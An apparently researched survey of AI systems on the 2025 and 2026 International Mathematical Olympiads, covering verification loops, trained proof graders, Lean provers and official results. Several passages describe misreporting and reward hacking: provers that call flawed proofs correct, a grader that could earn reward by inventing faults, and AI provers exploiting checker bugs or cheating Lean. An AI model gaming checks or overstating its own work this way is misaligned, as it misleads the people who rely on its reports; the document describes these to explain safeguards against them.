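Yichen Huang and Lin Yang took the same Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reported complete proofs of Problems 1 to 5. They thought that the model was mainly running out of room. Gemini could spend at most 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) on thinking before each reply, and even a trivial fact can take a few thousand. Its first attempt at an Olympiad problem nearly always used up the whole allowance. Their scaffold therefore spreads the work over many calls to the model:

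1. **Draft.** The prompt asks for a rigorous proof and tells the model not to guess. If it can't finish, it should present only the partial results that it can prove.
2. **Improve.** The model rereads its draft and continues with a fresh allowance of tokens.
3. **Criticise.** The same model, now with a grader's prompt, goes through the proof line by line and writes a "bug report".
4. **Review the report.** This step is optional. The model deletes any complaint that turns out to be mistaken.
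5. **Repair.** The model revises the proof in light of the report and returns to step 3. If it disagrees with a complaint, it explains the disputed step more clearly, as a researcher might after a referee has misread a paper.
6. **Accept or reject.** The scaffold accepts a proof that passes the check five times, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults.

The bug report separates critical errors from justification gaps. A critical error breaks the argument, such as deducing from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D, which fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1. The grader then ignores everything that depends on that step but still checks the independent parts. In a justification gap, the claim may be true but the argument for it is incomplete. The grader notes the gap, assumes the claim is true, and continues, so that one report can cover the whole proof.

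Huang and Yang found that the grader seldom missed a critical error, though it sometimes flagged steps that no mathematician would question. They did not measure its error rate. Their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the failure of three graders in the spring, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was not among those three and Huang and Yang's grader is told to list specific faults instead of giving marks.

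By October 2025 they had repeated the result with Grok 4 and GPT-5. Both solved the same five problems and failed on Problem 6. For that problem, Gemini found the obvious arrangement of 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that no other uses fewer. Its proof wrongly assumed that every tile lies either entirely to the left of the uncovered squares in its rows or entirely to the right. In the pinwheel pattern on the 4×4 grid, the large central tile is to the left of the uncovered square in the second row and to the right of the one in the third.

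### Hints, repeated runs and selection

The first version of the paper, in July, had an obvious weakness because Huang and Yang had told the model to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. A reader commenting on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* contrasted this with OpenAI and Google, which the reader believed had given no hints, though Google had given its model some general ones. A contestant would think of both techniques. But the proof of Problem 1 does use induction, by removing one side of the triangle and repeating, so the hint saved the model from exploring approaches that lead nowhere.

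Huang and Yang replied that the hints only saved computation. When they removed the hints from the prompts and changed nothing else, they still got proofs of both problems but used more computation. They did not say how much more. All the later proofs with Grok 4 and GPT-5 also used no hints, so the scaffold can solve these problems without them.

The number of runs is a more serious gap. The paper's instructions are to run the whole procedure "some number of times", in parallel or in sequence, until it gives a correct solution. Suppose the five checks let through one wrong proof in a hundred. A system that produces a hundred wrong proofs before a correct one would then have about a 63% chance of accepting at least one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Unlike a contestant, a person who knows the right answer can discard that proof and continue.

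It is unclear how much of this the authors did. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a blog post that collects reactions to the contest, quotes a critic, Jun Wu, who complained that the authors had added many steps and published only the concepts behind them. Someone who was apparently one of the authors replied, conceding that a person without a mathematical background would find it hard to get the same score. The reply also said that they had spent time checking the solutions carefully, that the prompts were general, and that they would soon release an automatic version. The checking may have been only a final confirmation, or it may have helped the authors decide which proofs to keep.

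They released the code, and MathArena ran it on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a later contest for university students. With the scaffold, Gemini earned 94.5% of the marks, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants. Gemini alone earned 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd. Because the scaffold's developers had no part in running the test, it is much better evidence that the scaffold works than their own result. But it doesn't show how often the scaffold would solve five problems at the IMO, where Gemini alone is far weaker.

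The two scores were measured differently, so the real gain is probably smaller than the rise from 13.3 points to 35, though still large. The 13.3 is an average over four submissions that independent judges marked. The 35 is the best result from an unknown number of runs, and the authors checked the proofs themselves.

### Training a model to grade proofs

Huang and Yang relied on Gemini's existing ability to find mistakes, while DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, directly trained a model to find them. In November 2025 it released an open-weight model for writing proofs in prose. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the model in enough detail to follow every stage.

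They began with the grader. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults, and predicts the score. If the experts' score is s and the prediction is s′, the reward is

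1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that the answer follows the required format. A grader that gives 1 to a proof worth 0.5 therefore earns 0.5.

This reward has a loophole because a grader can earn it in full by correctly giving a bad proof a 0 while reporting a fault in a step that is fine. Such a report would be useless for repairing the proof. So the researchers trained a second grader, a "meta-verifier", to check the first one's reports. Experts had scored some of these reports for whether the faults were real and justified the score. The researchers then multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to zero.

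The average quality score of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the predicted scores. However, the quality scores came from the meta-verifier, and the grader had just been trained to raise them, so the true gain may be smaller.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The prover could now learn from the grader's scores. It had the same fault as the models in *Proof or Bluff?*, though. When it had to write a proof and assess it in a single reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate grader easily found errors. Shao and colleagues responded by making self-assessment part of the reward. The prover writes a proof Y and then an evaluation Z of its own proof, including a score s′. If the format is right, it earns

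R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m,

where s is the grader's score for the proof and m is the meta-verifier's score for the evaluation. The table shows some possible cases, with values of m chosen for illustration.

| Proof | s | s′ | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct, and the prover says so | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| correct, but the prover calls it worthless | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |
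| small gaps, which the prover admits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| small gaps, but the prover claims full marks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.06 = 0.44 |
| wrong, and the prover admits it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| wrong, but the prover claims full marks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A prover gains nothing by bluffing about a flaw in its proof and little by admitting it. It gains most by fixing the flaw before it answers. The prompt also includes an explicit warning: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

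Under this formula, the prover does best by stating the more likely verdict with full confidence, even when it has doubts. Suppose the prover thinks its proof has a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being worthless. Leaving m aside, claiming a 1 earns 60% of the self-assessment reward on average, claiming a 0.5 earns 50%, and claiming a 0 earns 40%.

Self-assessment may not be essential. Moshkov and colleagues largely copied this reward for the system that won gold in 2026, but they set the two weights to 1 and 0, which removes the self-assessment term. Their system has separate graders check each proof, so the prover's honesty about its own work may not matter much.

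### Labels without people

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler, and the grader needed new examples to keep up. Experts were too slow to supply them, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The grader examines each new proof many times, independently.
2. Whenever it reports a fault, several runs of the meta-verifier vote on whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score survive this vote, the proof gets that score. If no report of a fault survives, the proof gets a 1. Anything in between goes to an expert or into the bin.

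A proof can get a 0 even when most of the reports list no errors. Suppose six of eight reports list none and the other two describe the same missing case. If the meta-verifier confirms both complaints, and the rule requires two, the proof gets a 0. That makes sense for mathematics, because a real gap leaves a proof incomplete no matter how many readers miss it.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels completely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every copy of the grader missed some type of mistake, the procedure would label proofs containing it as correct, and the next grader would learn to accept them.

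### Sixty-four checks

The prover and the final grader are the same model, which can write up to 128,000 tokens in one attempt. On hard problems, it often found flaws in its proof but had too few tokens left to fix them. For these problems, Shao and colleagues used a search that resembles Huang and Yang's loop on a much larger scale.

The search starts with 64 proofs of a problem and grades each one 64 times, producing 4,096 reports. It then takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores and selects eight reports on each, preferably ones that identify faults. It requests a separate revision of the proof based on each selected report, which gives up to 512 new proofs per round. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

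DeepSeek's experts marked the results. The model solved Problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 IMO, for 35 points, and earned 73.8% on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. Both were gold-medal scores. On the 2024 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It outperformed the Deep Think model that had won gold on the easier half of Google's proof problems, and was somewhat behind but competitive on the harder half.

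All three exams were at least four months old when the model was released, so its training data may have included some of the solutions. But Nvidia officially scored 30 points on the new 2026 problems with a closely related method, so memorization is unlikely to explain much of the result.

Moshkov and colleagues also tested how strict a grader should be. They took 300 proofs from their development runs, used a jury of three models from other companies to decide which were correct, and compared several rules for accepting a proof.

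| Rule for acceptance | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General model, all 8 checks pass | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Model fine-tuned on proofs and grading, all 8 pass | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| That model and one trained by reinforcement learning, all 16 pass | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| The same two models, at least 14 of 16 pass | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The rule they used in the contest, which requires all 16 checks to pass, rejects four out of five correct proofs. Rejecting a correct proof does less harm than accepting a wrong one, because a rejected proof stays in the pool and can be improved in the next round, while accepting a wrong proof ends the search. The strict rule helps explain why these systems need so much computation. The contest run generated about 2.3 billion tokens for six problems.

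The jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs that this rule accepted, and a 6 to another. The remaining proof was worthless because it wrongly assumed that rearranging the columns of a grid would not change the problem. All three versions of the model passed it in all 24 of their checks.

### Gold from smaller models

In 2026 much smaller models reached the same score on the 2025 problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses only 3 billion for any one token. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an earlier open-weight model with a gold-level score, has 671 billion and uses 37 billion. The smaller model solved Problems 1 to 5. A co-author who won an IMO gold medal in 2015 marked four of the proofs. The team had a model mark the proof of Problem 2 against a reference solution, because the proof was a long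 calculation with coordinates. This marking was weaker than Google's or MathArena's.

In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained SU-01, another model of the same size, and reported its scores after each stage of training. The last two columns give its results on the easier and harder halves of Google's proof problems.

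| Stage | Easier half | Harder half |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| Imitating worked solutions, checks and repairs | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on whole proofs | 77.1% | 38.1% |
| Adding a Huang–Yang loop | 91.0% | 49.5% |

Surprisingly, rewarding final answers helped a great deal, as the third row shows. DeepSeek's researchers had argued that this is a poor way to teach proofs, and the results in *Proof or Bluff?* seemed to confirm it. The model here had just been trained to imitate careful proofs, and perhaps it kept writing that way while it was trained to find the right answers. On the harder problems, rewarding whole proofs still added another 13 percentage points.

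On the 2025 IMO, SU-01 scored 21 points with a single attempt at each problem, marked automatically, and 35 with the loop, marked by experts. Its scores on problems 1 and 3 each rose from one point to seven. It also scored 35 on the 2026 US olympiad, matching the best of 340 students, whose median score was 6. On the 2025 US olympiad, which had different problems, the best public model available at the time averaged 10.3.

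SU-01 also failed Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO. Its proof relied on the false assumption that rearranging the columns of the grid makes no difference, the same kind of mistake that Nvidia's graders missed.

### What the model, the scaffold and the training contributed

The underlying model clearly affects the score. MathArena tested every model with the same procedure, and totals ranged from 2.9 to 16 points. With Huang and Yang's scaffold, Gemini, Grok 4 and GPT-5 all solved five problems. This doesn't show that a good scaffold makes the choice of model unimportant, because Problem 6 was so much harder than the rest that systems of quite different ability could all stop at 35 points.

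On Google's harder proof problems, where models had more room to improve, SU-01 gained 32 percentage points from training and 11 from the loop, so training supplied about three quarters of the improvement. In Moshkov and colleagues' experiments with a much larger model, search added more than training. On their development set of 30 problems, worth 210 points, the general version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, without the extra training on proofs, had accepted proofs worth 34 points after one round of search and 145 after eight. Over the same rounds, one specially trained version rose from 47 to 152 and the other from 70 to 147. Each version graded its own proofs, so these figures partly reflect how strict it was. If the best unaccepted proofs also count, the general version reached 162 points, the better of the trained ones 180, and all three together 188, with a larger budget.

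These results are compatible if a loop mostly brings out ability that a model already has. Nemotron 3 Ultra could already write many of the proofs, though not reliably at the first attempt, while SU-01's starting model had to learn how. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI made a similar suggestion in the spring of 2025, when o3-mini was scoring less than one point on the US olympiad. He thought the model already had much of what it needed to solve those problems and required only minor improvements. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gains from Huang and Yang's scaffold, which involved no new training, fit this view well.

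The training of the small models also depended on large ones. SU-01 was trained to imitate 338,000 examples generated by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and DeepSeekMath-V2 graded its proofs during reinforcement learning. Nemotron-Cascade 2 was trained on about 800,000 proofs and gradings by the same DeepSeek model. A 30-billion-parameter model can reach a gold-level score, but nobody has shown that it could do so without using a much larger model in training.

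The division between scaffold and training is also becoming less clear. SU-01 was trained to criticise and repair proofs, and it can follow a single line of reasoning for more than 100,000 tokens, about three times Gemini's limit in Huang and Yang's experiments. OpenAI's model, which could reason for hours, may have done much of its drafting and checking in the same way, without a program prompting it to look for mistakes.

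## Formal provers on the 2025 Olympiad

ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle, which write their proofs in Lean, solved the same five problems of the 2025 Olympiad as the natural-language models from OpenAI and Google, but under easier conditions. People translated the problems into Lean for both systems, Seed-Prover finished its fifth proof after the deadline, and Harmonic did not report how long Aristotle took.

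### Seed-Prover and its lemmas

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, explains its system in *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025). AlphaProof writes one tactic at a time and gets a response from Lean after each. Seed-Prover reasons at length in prose and then writes a whole Lean proof. The weakness of writing a whole proof at once is that a single mistake can make Lean reject all of it, so Seed-Prover divides its proofs into lemmas, which are smaller statements with their own proofs. For Problem 3, the one about bonza functions, an outline might look like this:

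```lean
lemma case_one (f : ℕ → ℕ) (hf : Bonza f)
    (h : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ f p > 1) :
    ∀ n > 0, f n = n := by sorry

lemma case_two (f : ℕ → ℕ) (hf : Bonza f)
    (h : ¬ ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ f p > 1) :
    ∀ n > 0, f n ≤ 4 * n := by sorry

theorem bound (f : ℕ → ℕ) (hf : Bonza f) :
    ∀ n > 0, f n ≤ 4 * n := by
  intro n hn
  by_cases h : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ f p > 1
  · have := case_one f hf h n hn
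    omega
  · exact case_two f hf h n hn
```

`Bonza f` means that f satisfies the condition in the problem. One lemma covers functions with f(p) > 1 for some odd prime p, and the other covers the rest. The theorem already follows from the two lemmas, so all that remains is to replace each `sorry` with a proof.

Lean can check each lemma separately, so Seed-Prover can keep the lemmas that Lean accepts and use the error messages to revise the rest. Some revisions only fix the syntax, while others change the whole approach. Seed-Prover can also combine lemmas from different attempts.

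Seed-Prover has three settings, which use increasing amounts of test-time compute:

- The light setting makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each up to 8 to 16 times, which takes an hour or two. It solved a problem from 2022 that had taken 8,192 attempts without revision.
- The medium setting also gives each difficult lemma its own series of attempts and revisions. The resulting proofs can be more than 1,000 lines long.
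- The heavy setting begins with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, for example that an unknown function never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove each one. After some days it has several thousand facts, and it gives a few hundred of the most promising to the medium setting.

The heavy setting can begin without a plan for a solution. Chen, Gu and colleagues argue that this lets the system solve problems that its model can't solve in prose. They also found that the hardest facts to prove were often the crucial ones.

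A separate program, Seed-Geometry, handles geometry and works much like AlphaGeometry. It solved 43 of 50 problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved 42 of the same 50.

### Thirty points by the deadline

ByteDance took part at the IMO's invitation and had to submit its proofs by 18 July. Human experts wrote the Lean statements of the problems. When a problem asked for an answer, a ByteDance language model first suggested candidate answers.

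After three days, ByteDance Seed (2025) had complete solutions to Problems 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a partial one to Problem 1. The IMO certified a score of 30 points, which was a silver-medal score. (It would have won gold in 2024, when the threshold was 29.)

| Problem | Points | Time | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | four more days after the deadline | 4,000 lines |
| 2 | 7 | 2 seconds | none, solved by Seed-Geometry |
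| 3 | 7 | three days | 2,000 lines |
| 4 | 7 | three days | 4,000 lines |
| 5 | 7 | within one day | length not given |
| 6 | 0 | unsolved | none |

The two points for Problem 1 are unusual for a formal system, because Lean verification has no partial credit. Human graders awarded them for Seed-Prover's correct construction, although it lacked a complete proof that 0, 1 and 3 are the only possible numbers of sunny lines. The late proof of Problem 1 would have raised the score to 35, but the certified score is 30.

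Seed-Prover was slowest on Problem 1, which students found the easiest on the exam, perhaps partly because the problem depends on facts about lines and points that people can see at a glance. Models that wrote proofs in natural language had the same difficulty, but Lean makes it worse because every such fact needs a formal proof.

ByteDance also tested Seed-Prover on 155 older Olympiad problems. It solved 121 (78%), including 72 of 85 in algebra but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics. The overall rate probably overstates how well it would do on the non-geometry problems of a typical Olympiad, because combinatorics makes up less than a tenth of this collection and a much larger share of the contest. Its share here is probably small because most of the problems came from existing Lean collections, and combinatorics is hard to formalize.

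### Aristotle

Harmonic announced its result on 28 July. *Aristotle* (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that resembles AlphaProof more closely than Seed-Prover does. It builds Lean proofs step by step with a tree search. When a proof splits into several parts, it concentrates on the hardest one, as AlphaProof does. It also merges lines of search that reach the same situation, to avoid repeating work.

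A language model with more than 200 billion parameters chooses the steps. Before each step it reasons privately in prose, for longer if the step seems hard. It also writes comments into the proof, which it can still read after the private reasoning for that step is gone.

On difficult problems, Aristotle surrounds this search with a loop:

1. A language model writes a proof in prose.
2. It rewrites the proof as a series of lemmas, each with a very short proof.
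3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean and corrects any that Lean can't read.
4. The search tries to prove each lemma and then the original problem.
5. If the problem is still unsolved, the model sees which lemmas now have proofs and proposes new ones.

Aristotle can reach a correct formal proof from a flawed informal draft. In one draft for Problem 4, it confused a sequence that decreases at one step with a sequence that decreases forever, and concluded from a single decrease that the sequence must eventually become constant, which doesn't follow. A human marker could easily miss this error because the draft called both kinds of sequence "decreasing". Lean requires an exact statement, and Aristotle repaired the argument while formalizing it.

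Like AlphaProof, Aristotle kept training during the contest. AlphaProof trained on variations of the problem, whereas Aristotle learned from its attempts at the problem and its many lemmas. Harmonic's geometry solver is another fast system related to AlphaGeometry, and runs outside Lean.

Aristotle solved Problems 1 to 5. People translated the problem statements by hand, and the system translated all the lemmas. A language model with programming tools proposed the answers. Achim, Best and colleagues mention many parallel runs but give neither the running time nor the total computation. Emily Riehl asked Harmonic about the running time in a public discussion and got no reply there. Harmonic announced the result ten days after ByteDance's deadline, so Aristotle may have had considerably more time than ByteDance's system.

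Harmonic did not report that IMO coordinators had marked its proofs. Its case for a gold-level score rests on the published proofs, which Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* describes as not needing human checking.

### What prose adds to Lean

Both systems differ from AlphaProof mainly because they are built on language models that can reason in prose. AlphaProof chose each tactic directly from the state of the proof, without following a prose argument.

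Seed-Prover writes whole proofs and Aristotle writes single steps, but they solved the same five problems, so the choice between these methods seems to matter less.

Some direct evidence suggests that the prose helps. Harmonic's researchers at first had to force the model to write comments. Later in training they stopped forcing it, and it kept writing them even though it was rewarded only for finding proofs. Aristotle's proofs also contain ideas that look planned. For Problem 3 it defined the set of primes p with f(p) > 1, which does not appear in the problem but which a human solution also needs. AlphaProof's proof of the 2024 function problem had nothing comparable.

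ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (J. Chen, W. Chen and colleagues, December 2025) explicitly divides the work among three models. One writes a prose proof, another turns it into a Lean outline like the one above, and a third proves the lemmas. The third model can search Mathlib, run Python programs, and submit one lemma at a time to Lean. If it can't prove a lemma, the system writes a new prose proof and outline for that lemma. If it disproves one, the outline goes back for correction.

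The model that writes outlines earns a reward only if the outline has at least three lemmas, Lean accepts its structure, and another model rates it highly enough. It gets no reward if any lemma is false. Without these conditions, it could presumably earn the reward by restating the whole problem as a single lemma.

The new system solved Problems 1 to 5 again, in 16.5 hours, 36 seconds, 5 hours, 8 hours and 1 hour respectively. Only Problems 2 and 5 took less than the four and a half hours students are given. The computation per problem was equivalent to running one Nvidia H20 chip for about 20 days, but was spread over many chips. Solutions had been public for months by then, although ByteDance's researchers rule out any leak into the training data. The system also solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, a newer exam, within nine hours.

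On a collection of 660 older Putnam problems, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 88% with about 10 chip-days per problem. AlphaProof had solved 56% with about 500, though on a different type of chip. Seed-Prover's third model alone, without prose proofs or outlines, solved 54%. It used only about 0.4 chip-days per problem in that test, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025), so part of the full system's 34-percentage-point gain must come from using 25 times as much computation, not from the prose.

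Proofs are still longer when written in Lean. ByteDance's researchers estimate that one line of ordinary mathematics becomes 4 to 10 lines of formal code. Aristotle's proof of Problem 1 has 96,000 characters, about twice as many as the longest Olympiad solution in Mathlib's archive. The comparison is a little unfair to Aristotle, because people had shortened the archived proofs and moved generally useful parts elsewhere in the library.

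### What the machine checked

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and Lean's three standard axioms, unless the checker has a bug. A person can therefore trust a 4,000-line proof without understanding the argument, after reading only the statement, which may be 20 lines long.

Harmonic's proofs didn't quite meet this standard. Meiburg (2025) started a discussion of them, titled *Harmonic*, on the Lean community's chat, where readers soon noticed a tactic called `native_decide` in the proofs of Problems 3 and 4. This tactic compiles a calculation into an ordinary program, runs it, and adds the result as an axiom. The kernel doesn't check the calculation, so an error in the compiler could make Lean accept a false theorem.

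The disputed calculation in Problem 3 was that 2 divides 8 exactly three times, and one of those in Problem 4 was that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements. Kim Morrison reviewed all the uses and found them correct, though two caused errors when run and worked only because Lean then substituted a default value. Joseph Myers argued that a proof that needs such a review is an informal solution, however little there is to review. He said the same of geometry proofs from AlphaGeometry and similar programs, which depend on checking a diagram.

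By this definition, only Aristotle's solutions to Problems 1 and 5 were fully formal. Harmonic's claim that every solution was verified "down to foundational axioms" was therefore too strong. But nobody in the discussion found a mathematical error, and relying on a compiler to confirm that 8 = 2³ is not a good reason to doubt the result. Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, said the company could switch the tactic off with little loss of performance.

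The stricter rule makes more sense as a general policy. In reinforcement learning, a prover earns rewards for whatever the checker accepts. Myers had warned before the contest that AI systems can discover bugs in their checkers during training. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* now recommends treating unreviewed AI proofs as potentially malicious. Its strictest procedure starts with a trusted file containing only the theorem statement. The tool comparator then confirms that the submitted proof has exactly the same statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes checks by several independently written kernels.

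### Does the statement match the question?

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement matches the Olympiad problem. Problem 3, for example, asks for the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every bonza function f and every positive integer n. Lean's natural numbers ℕ include 0, so a translation that uses ℕ must explicitly exclude 0. If it doesn't, the function that always equals 1 is still bonza, because 1 divides every integer, but at n = 0 the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 0. No constant then works, and the correct answer of 4 cannot be proved.

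A translator might express "the smallest constant" with Lean's infimum, a standard way to write a greatest lower bound. Lean defines the infimum of an empty set of real numbers as 0. If no constant satisfies the translated conditions, a prover could give a short, valid proof that the answer is 0, and every kernel would accept it.

When a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, the answer can be true but only restate the question. "The smallest c that works" is a true answer to Problem 3, and Lean would accept it if the format allowed it. A person has to decide whether an answer is explicit enough, or write the formal statement so that only a number fits. Both companies avoided this by putting a proposed answer into the statement before the prover started.

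Such errors are common when machines do the translation. *Euclean* (2026) tested Aristotle on 100 automatically formalized geometry problems. Aristotle proved 25 and left 19 unresolved, and the remaining 56 were false or otherwise mistranslated. Seed-Prover 1.5 also proved the Lean versions of some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but those versions were accidentally trivial, and its developers left them out of their results.

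The risk was much lower at the Olympiad, where experts translated only six problems and both companies published their Lean proofs. Still, a reader found that the theorems in Harmonic's statement files didn't match those in its solution files. This is the kind of discrepancy that comparator would flag, though it doesn't show that either version was wrong.

Two faithful translations can also differ in difficulty. Problem 1 can be stated in terms of lines in the plane, as in Myers's version, or as equations in natural numbers, which may be easier for a prover. Myers published neutral Lean statements so that companies could use the same ones, and believed the IMO was ready to supply its own, but ByteDance and Harmonic each wrote their own. Achim replied that there had been no official AI competition and so no official statements to use.

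## Full marks at the 2026 Olympiad

The 2026 Olympiad ended in Shanghai on 20 July. Seven of the 666 contestants scored 42 out of 42. AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), received the same score under official marking. Within weeks, other developers and testers reported full marks for several more models, mostly on weaker evidence.

An easy paper doesn't explain these scores, since the gold threshold was 29, six points lower than in 2025, and about 1% of contestants got full marks in each year. The US team, which came second out of 117, had difficulty with Problem 3. According to the official marks in the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*, all six members solved Problems 1 and 4, but only two solved Problem 3, and three others got 4 points each for it.

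### The official entries

According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and had to submit their solutions to the IMO's organisers for marking within a time limit. For Nvidia's entry, the limit was four and a half hours, according to Moshkov and colleagues. Xiaohongshu said the rules strictly prohibited human intervention during the test. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, had said in 2025 that the IMO could not check this.

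The scores are well supported. 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Dolinar's confirmation that Huawei's solutions "have achieved a perfect score of 42 points". Huawei called its system the first AI agent to get full marks, while Xiaohongshu said that no large language model had previously done so under official judging. Official graders also gave Nvidia 30 points, which shows that they were not simply generous to machines.

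Huawei entered a system called Celia (小艺 in Chinese). 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, describes it as an agent optimised for the contest rather than a general-purpose model. It turned each problem into a formal representation, reasoned in many steps while rechecking intermediate results, and called outside tools for symbolic computation and geometric drawing. The article does not name the formal language, so it is unclear whether Celia used a proof checker like Lean.

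Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 is somewhat easier to examine. On 14 August, the company released an open-weight version, dots3-note Preview, which has 280 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026), a South China Morning Post article, describes dots-note-3.0 as the lightest of three models in its family.

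Van Weelie (2026) explains in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* that the system scoring 42 points was a separate branch of the model, running inside a scaffold Xiaohongshu had built for its own use. The scaffold generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Someone who downloads the public model therefore gets neither that branch nor the scaffold. The release also came a month after the contest, too late to meet the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge.

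The companies announced their results within two days of the contest's end, although coordinators in 2025 had wanted AI companies to wait at least a week. Relations with OpenAI, whose announcement had started the dispute over timing, seem to have improved. OpenAI was a "Diamond sponsor" of the IMO Association in 2026 and gave every gold medallist a year of ChatGPT Pro, according to IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners*.

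### A single model without tools

The official entries used elaborate systems, but a general-purpose model could apparently do as well without one. On 24 July, eight days after the second exam, Anthropic published a test of its new model, Claude Opus 5, in its *System Card* (2026). The model's knowledge cutoff was May 2026, so it could not have read solutions to the exam problems during training.

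Anthropic gave Opus 5 each problem and asked for a rigorous, self-contained proof. The model had no tools or scaffold, and each attempt was limited to 256,000 tokens. If an attempt ran out of tokens, Anthropic repeated it with the model set to think less, which was necessary for one solution. Apart from that retry, a full set of six proofs took at most about 1.5 million tokens. Nvidia's system had generated about 2.3 billion tokens to earn 30 points.

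The marking was less independent than the IMO's:

1. For each problem, a model wrote a marking scheme, which Anthropic checked against public solutions.
2. Opus 5 wrote four separate solutions to each problem, 24 in all.
3. Three other models marked every solution, and Anthropic counted it as correct only if all three agreed. They accepted all 24.
4. Human experts then marked one solution to each problem and gave all six full marks. Anthropic had fixed in advance that they would mark the first of the four, so it could not pick the best.

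The human check matters because two of the three model judges were older Claude models, which may miss the same errors, as Nvidia's verifiers did. The experts' marks are good evidence that the model can solve the exam paper, but the claim that it did so in all four attempts depends mainly on the model judges.

### Solutions in Lean

AFP reported that Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 exam to several AI systems and said one from the start-up Axiom Math was among those that got full marks. That system was presumably AxiomProver, a group of AI agents that work together to write Lean proofs without human help.

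Axiom Math has published the system's proofs from an earlier contest, the Putnam of December 2025, which give an idea of how much work such proofs take. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the system solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days. Its solution to Problem A3 took 165 minutes and 8 million tokens, and the proof has 1,333 lines and contains 78 theorems. Problem A1 took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens, and its proof is about half as long.

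That is about 30 times as many tokens as Anthropic allowed Opus 5 for a prose proof. The comparison is rough because the problems come from different contests, but it suggests that formal proofs still take considerably more tokens to produce. But anyone with a laptop can check a formal proof. Axiom's repository contains the source of every proof and a graph of how each proof's parts depend on each other.

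*Magenta* (2026) describes a system that tries to combine the benefits of prose and Lean on the 2026 Olympiad problems. The system reasons in prose, then writes a Lean proof that must pass Lean and SafeVerify, a tool that catches attempts to cheat the checker. A final judge compares the original problem and the prose argument with the Lean statement and proof. If the prose contains an argument that the Lean proof leaves out, the judge rejects the solution as incomplete.

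This last step guards against mistranslated statements, though the final judge can make mistakes too. Magenta's developers had the solutions marked twice more, once by OpenAI's coding agent Codex and once by a former IMO medallist.

### Informal tests and their prices

Besides Axiom's system, Das credited models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 42 points each. Das concluded that "the frontier of AI has officially moved well past IMO math". The claim comes from a LinkedIn post and deserves less weight than the official scores.

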